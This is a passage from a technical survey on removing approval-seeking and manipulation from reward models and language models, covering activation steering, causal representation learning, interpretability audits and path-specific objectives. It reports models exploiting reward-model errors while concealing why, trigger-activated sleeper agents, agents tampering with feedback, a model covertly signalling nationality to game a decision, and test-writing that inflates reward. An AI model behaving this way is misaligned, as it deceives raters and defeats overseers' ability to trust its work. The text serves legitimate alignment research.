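Researchers can apply the same method to a reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, call their version mechanistic reward shaping. If p is a direction of length one and h is the reward model's final activation for an answer, they replace h with

h − α(p · h)p.

The term p · h measures how far the activation points along p, and setting α to 1 removes that component entirely. The reward model then computes its score from the remaining activation, without retraining.

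In tests of five public reward models, an older one chose a correct solution to a maths problem over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Four newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length. One of them chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. Removing the length direction changed the older model's figures to 45.8% and 46.6%, and the newer one's to 81.9% and 75.5%. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed.

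Sycophancy was harder to remove. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less support for users who were right.

This seems to conflict with the clean separation that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, but they studied language models, and the two directions for agreement partly realigned in later layers. Fein and colleagues intervened at the final layer of reward models, where a user's correct suggestion and the correct answer may already have merged into one signal. Chen and colleagues' finding that opinions arrive before the answer also suggests that an earlier intervention might work better, though none of these studies tested that in a reward model.

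### When a direction changes approval

If removing a direction lowers an answer's predicted approval, the direction may be manipulative, or it may help a reward model or a rater recognise good answers. Researchers can't tell which from the drop alone, even if they have labelled the direction "confidence" or "agreement".

Fein and colleagues' work on confidence shows both possibilities. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They then measured the correlation between this preference and whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. A higher correlation means the reward model favours confident wording more often on questions it gets right than on questions it gets wrong.

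| Reward model | Unchanged | Confidence directions half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B, so a large part of that model's preference for confidence was indiscriminate. In the two Llama-based models, full removal discarded useful information along with the bias. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, half removal helped but full removal hurt, which suggests the same directions carried both false confidence and a valid signal of reliability.

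A related test used correct answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". At first, Skywork-Qwen-8B almost always preferred the version without the phrase on one knowledge benchmark, whether or not it had identified the answer as correct. After the researchers removed the uncertainty direction, its preference partly tracked accuracy: it chose the version without the phrase 69.6% of the time when it had identified the correct answer and 49.7% when it had not.

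The same problem arises with human approval. In the running example, suppose a developer removes one of two directions from the new model, and 60% of its answers are still right.

| | Approval of right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 90% | 70% | 82.0% |
| Without direction A | 88% | 45% | 70.8% |
| Without direction B | 72% | 69% | 70.8% |

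Each direction contributes 11.2 points to approval. Direction A raises approval mostly on wrong answers, whereas direction B makes raters much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who removed both as "approval-seeking" would lose B, which gave raters good reason to approve. Nothing in the activations distinguishes the two directions, so the developer has to know which answers are right and show the altered answers to people.

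### Learning the split from the ratings

Removing directions one at a time requires researchers to guess which features cause trouble. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to learn which features to exclude instead. CausalRM splits the reward model's summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training changes that part to make the predictions fail. Another training term makes the two parts together retain enough information to reconstruct the original summary.

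CausalRM picked the preferred answer 85.6% of the time on unfamiliar maths benchmarks, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar dialogue benchmarks, it scored 62.3%, compared with 59.7% for the standard model. Its rewards for maths solutions also varied little with the length of the solution.

However, "causal" has a narrow meaning here. The method pushes anything that predicts raters' choices out of the non-causal part. If raters reliably reward flattery, flattery helps predict their choices, so it belongs in the causal part even if it is a bad reason for approval.

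The sycophancy test does not address this problem. Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then made the phrase equally common in both at test time. CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue, compared with 11.4 for the standard model. This shows that CausalRM is better at resisting an artificial cue that stops predicting which answer is preferred, but the phrase contains no flattery or endorsement of users' mistakes.

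Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, examine when such a split is possible in principle. They assume that hidden features generate each text, and try to recover the "non-spurious" ones, which reflect what people really want. They prove two results:

- *With a known marker of the unwanted features*, such as length, researchers can recover the features that are independent of it. The marker needs at least two values, and changing it must sufficiently alter the distribution of the unwanted features.
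- *Without a marker*, they can use several raters who respond to different sets of features, and recover what all the raters share. The proof assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features, and that both the features and the weights vary enough. Every rater must respond to all the wanted features, and no unwanted feature may influence every rater.

In both cases, the guarantee covers the wanted features as a group. It does not label one as correctness and another as clarity.

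The result with a marker can over-correct in the same way as adjusting for length, because it treats useful detail as unwanted when that detail tends to make answers longer.

The other result depends on differences between raters. Suppose one rater responds to correctness, clarity and flattery, and another to correctness, clarity and length. The method keeps what they share, correctness and clarity, as the developer would hope. If both also respond to flattery, the method keeps that too, because nothing in their ratings distinguishes a shared weakness from a shared value. If one rater ignores clarity, the method drops it. The result therefore requires that no weakness be universal, which is doubtful for approval, since many people like agreement and respond to confident wording.

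In their experiments with text, Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a marker. They added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in training, then changed how often it appeared with correct answers. Their reward model's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. This supports the method for a cue that researchers can name and measure, but does not show whether it works on real text when the cues are unknown.

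### Planted and unplanned deception

Mediation and steering start with a behaviour researchers already know about. A *probe*, which predicts some property of an answer from a model's activations, might also detect misleading answers that raters miss. Earlier research tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

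Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their programming model, whose faulty programs had won more approval after ordinary reward training. The original probe compared activations for "yes" and "no" answers when the model was asked whether it was a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's simple direction with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on their model, though it worked well on the sleeper agent.

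A likely explanation is that the sleeper agent's training gave it a distinct internal state for writing flawed code, while the other model may have had none. The other model's programs could have misled raters because reward training favoured code that passed simple tests. In that case, a faulty program would still gain approval manipulatively, but there would be no internal signal of deceit for the probe to find.

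Anthropic's auditing study had more success, but it also used a model built for the purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why. It also began exploiting the five they had held out, which suggests it had learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

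Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training. Some used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

| Team's access | Outcome | Elapsed working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 | 1.5 |
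| Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 11 | 31 |
| Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 6 | 10 |
| Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | more than 14 | more than 70 |

The fastest team, a single researcher, found a feature for reward-model errors by entering a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors". Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, would have ranked one of the invented documents 20th, so interpretability was not essential to that success. However, when auditors started from examples of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate, text search usually failed but sparse autoencoders could find the relevant features.

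The researchers also used steering to look for features that caused the behaviour. When they changed activations by a large amount, the size of the effect identified the relevant features, but its sign was often wrong, so a feature linked to a behaviour could appear to suppress it. An auditor can ignore the sign when looking for leads, but it matters for dividing an approval gain among paths because it determines whether each path added or removed approval.

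Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they trained the model further to resist questioning, the conversational methods they tried failed, but one feature became active when the model exploited several different errors. This feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical writing in the original model, so its activity alone would not identify manipulation. They did not run a new auditing game to see whether investigators would have recognised the feature's significance.

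Marks and colleagues caution that their methods may work less well when a behaviour comes from many diffuse influences in training instead of from documents that state it outright. Ordinary ratings are closer to the diffuse case, because they consist of thousands of separate choices and no document states that raters trust a confident tone.

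## Training a model on only the legitimate paths

A developer could try to reward a model only for approval that arrives along chosen paths, instead of measuring afterwards where the approval came from. Farquhar and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name *path-specific objectives*. The developer chooses a part of the world that the model should not use as a means to an end. Training then calculates every reward as if that part had turned out as it would have under some default action. The model can still change that part, but it gets no reward for doing so.

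### Delicate and stable states

A state here means any part of the world that the model's actions can affect, such as a user's political beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is *subtle* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it. For example, people may disagree about which political beliefs are better, or the law may forbid deliberately steering the state, as with market prices. A state is *manipulable* if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

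Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people already think for themselves amid many competing influences, but say that stability seems hard to prove.

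A rater's belief about an answer is clearly manipulable but less clearly subtle, since everyone agrees that the belief should be true. Developers often can't check whether it is true, but when they can, they can reward correctness directly.

### The objective and its default

Let Z(a) be the value that the delicate state takes after action a, and let R(a, z) be the reward for that action when the delicate state has value z. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest E[R(a, Z(a))]. A path-specific objective replaces this with

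E[R(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is the default action. Subtracting E[R(ā, Z(ā))] would give a natural direct effect with the delicate state as the mediator. That term is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action is best.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

| Default | Value given to the delicate state | What the developer needs |
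|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become if a trusted policy were acting | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What a simple rule predicts from its previous value | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
| Fixed state | Its value at the time of the decision | A record of that value, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled option and the other two to be shortcuts. In all three cases, the default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns.

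### The person on the path

The first test is a small puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the developer protects the person's position by fixing it at its current value in the reward calculation, the person still counts as being on the path after the push. The short way then earns 0 and the long way earns 1, so the agent takes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for pushing would have worked equally well, but they designed the method for cases where nobody can write the right penalty.

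The agent still responds to the delicate state. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the fixed value becomes "in the river" and the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what people would want. This behavior is less attractive when the delicate state is a rater's beliefs. A model that misled her by accident would have no incentive to correct her false belief, and could still earn approval by relying on it.

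### Preferences that drift anyway

The second test used an existing simulation of a service that recommends articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more loyal and visited more often, and the simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Every so often, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones. This rewarded recommenders for making their users more predictable.

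Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, since they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. To choose which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if users' preferences had followed the default. They tried all three defaults: preferences frozen at their starting values, preferences simulated under random recommendations, and a rule that slightly strengthened each user's favourite topic.

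All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. But removing the incentive could not stop the drift, because users' preferences in this simulation were not stable. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

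A model can also influence users systematically without having an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues credit this point to *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) and give the example of a user for whom the most interesting articles also happen to be radicalising. A recommender trained only to interest him would radicalise him as a side effect. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for saving users' time might learn to leave out caveats, which would make users overconfident even though it got no reward for their confidence.

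*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a sharper counterexample. It involves a system that a person can tell to shut down, and that is trained to ignore its own influence on that instruction. This training objective is a special case of a path-specific objective. Manipulating the person also brings the system a small separate reward, so it manipulates her even though it has no incentive to change her instruction. On average, she ends up worse off than if the system had shut down.

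### If the protected state is the rater's belief

The obvious way to apply the method to approval, protecting the rater's belief about the answer, removes the model's incentive to inform as well as its incentive to mislead. In the four-node graph, every influence on approval passes through that belief. If training holds the belief at the value the old model's answer would have produced, the expected approval is 60% whatever the new model writes, so a correct answer, a wrong answer and a page of compliments all get the same reward.

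*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) demonstrated this with two toy games. In one, an army that is strong 90% of the time either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees the move and attacks only if it believes the army is weak. The army earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the move that suits its strength, which is retreating when weak. Ordinary training taught a weak army to bluff by defending, because that earned 2 instead of 1. When the researchers cut the path from the army's move to the opponent's decision, only the suitability of the move mattered, and the army learned to be honest.

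In the other game, one player knows a hidden number and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more by causing a particular wrong bet. The signaller can gain only by influencing the other player, so when that path was cut, every policy was equally good and it learned nothing. Its signals therefore gave the other player no information about the number. A chatbot that answers questions is much closer to this signaller than to the army.

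Sahbane and colleagues had more success with *shielding*, which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects any that fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But their check tested every possible situation and compared the other player's belief with the truth. Like the penalty on agreeing with false claims, the method works only where someone can recognise a falsehood.

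### Protecting something narrower

A developer could let the rater's belief about the answer change and protect only her mood, or only the beliefs she held before reading. Suppose a cheerful rater approves more often, whatever she thinks of the answer. The table shows whether training would still reward each of four kinds of answer.

| What the answer does | Belief about the answer protected | Mood protected | Prior beliefs protected |
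|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct solution and explains it well | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supports its claim with an invented study | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheers the rater up with praise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agrees with a mistake she already believes | No | Yes | Yes |

Protecting the rater's mood is the most useful of the three options, because it removes the reward for one kind of flattery and keeps the reward for good work. It doesn't remove the reward for the invented study, which works by changing what the rater believes about the answer. Protecting only that belief would make things worse here, because pleasing the rater would become the model's only way to earn approval.

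Protecting a user's prior beliefs would not stop a model from being sycophantic, because the model can win approval without changing them. When a user already thinks that muscle turns into fat, the model can agree, much as the agent takes the short way when the person is already in the river. Protecting prior beliefs would also remove part of the reward for teaching. If a model explains a concept that helps the user recognise a good answer, the approval that comes from her better understanding would no longer count.

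*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection to judging a system by a person's initial preferences. If someone endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Such training may also fail to stop a system from influencing people. In one of the paper's examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant motivates him to become one, and he then hates the life.

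Using the preferences he would have developed without the system allows his preferences to change over time. But it gives the system no credit for helping him improve beyond that, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In several of their examples, the only policy this allowed was to do nothing.

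### Borrowing the default from a trusted model

Taking the default from a trusted model does not solve the problem if belief is still the protected state. If raters approved 70% of the trusted model's answers, for example, the model in training would receive 70% approval for anything it wrote.

The trusted model is more useful if the developer protects a feature of the answer instead of a state of the rater. An editor could reduce the flattery in each answer to the level the trusted model would have used. A rater would judge the edited version, and her rating would be used as the reward for the original. Her belief could then respond to accuracy and clarity, but extra flattery would not raise the reward. In the running example, training would reward the new model for the 66% approval its answers would earn with the old level of flattery, not for the 82% they actually earned.

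This method uses the path-specific effect described earlier as the reward, which depends heavily on what the editor changes. An editor who removed only compliments would leave the invented study in place, while one who also corrected mistakes would hide errors that should lower the model's approval. Any flattery the editor missed would still be rewarded, so training could favour subtler flattery.

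### A rater beyond the model's influence

Another approach is to collect approval from someone the model cannot influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) came close to this with agents that could tamper with the record of their own feedback in a 3D game. At each step, the agent drew two actions independently from the same policy, carried out one, and received feedback on the other. If the action it carried out inflated the feedback, the inflated feedback still applied only to the other action.

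An agent trained in the standard way tampered in 78% of episodes. The two versions with decoupled approval tampered in 6% and 12%, compared with 6% for an agent whose feedback was secure. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a special case of their own method, where the delicate state is the mechanism that generates the reward.

The guarantee assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every possible action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues note that it fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback only on themselves. A persuasive answer is such an action, because a rater has to read it to judge it, and reading it exposes her to whatever makes it persuasive. A second reader who did not write the prompt would not share the user's mood and loyalties, but the text could still influence her. Giving her an AI adviser would help her spot tricks, though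 *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* points out that the incentive to deceive remains, because her preferences still lie on the path from the model's behaviour to its feedback.

A more practical version could use simulated purchases like those Liang and colleagues showed their raters. The simulation can exclude the conversation, so the assistant cannot improve the outcome of a given purchase by describing the product more favourably. It still has an incentive to guide the customer towards a good choice. In the human study, regret was based on whether buyers chose to return the product. The regret rate was 64% for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the one trained with simulated outcomes.

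This replaces part of the rater's belief with better information instead of holding it at a default, so the model keeps its incentive to inform the rater. It works only if someone can simulate the outcome, and because the rater remembers the conversation, the model's charm may still affect the rating.

Showing raters the outcome reduces the reward for a misleading answer, but it can also reward a model for bringing about that outcome by hidden means. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, before a second step decided on the loan from the rewritten text. They had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. When they scored each rewrite by the decision that a frozen copy of a model then made, the rewriting model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its text. It did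 not do this when an AI rater judged the rewrite without seeing the loan decision.

### Why a poor estimate may be good enough

Training can remove a model's incentive to influence a protected variable as long as the model's action cannot change the value used for that variable, but measuring how much a path contributes also requires that value to be correct under the default. Farquhar and colleagues say that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify their path-specific effects without further assumptions. Each of their three defaults still removes the incentive, even where it poorly predicts how the state would have evolved.

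A poor default can still distort other incentives. Suppose a developer protects the presentation of answers in the running example. If the default is the old presentation, correcting a wrong answer raises approval by 40 points. If the developer mistakenly uses the new presentation as the default, the same correction raises approval by only 20. Neither default rewards the model for changing its presentation, but the mistake halves the reward for accuracy. A developer who wanted to report the share of approval due to presentation would need the correct default.

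The developer also needs a causal graph that separates the protected state from everything else, and a way to observe that state. Farquhar and colleagues list both as obstacles and note that beliefs are especially hard to observe. They add that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical question, so the disagreements about what counts as manipulation arise here too.

### Language models

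No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on a path-specific objective that protects a rater's beliefs or mood. The evidence for the method comes from puzzles, toy games and simulations.

*MONA*, which has the same first author as the original proposal, describes a closely related method. It trains a model on one step at a time, using the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This removes the paths that run from an action through later steps to later rewards. In one test, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured reward rose while its programs failed better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

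MONA does not block the path through the rater's belief. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. They add that a model still has an incentive to manipulate whoever supplies the overseer's judgement.

Work on sycophancy shows how blocking too much could go wrong in a language model. One remedy trains the model to give the answer it would have given in a neutral setting, which resembles holding its behaviour at a default. Tang (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, reports that this works but also teaches the model to ignore context. The model gets worse at following harmless developer instructions and at keeping secrets, and neither deception rates nor capability benchmarks reveal the damage.
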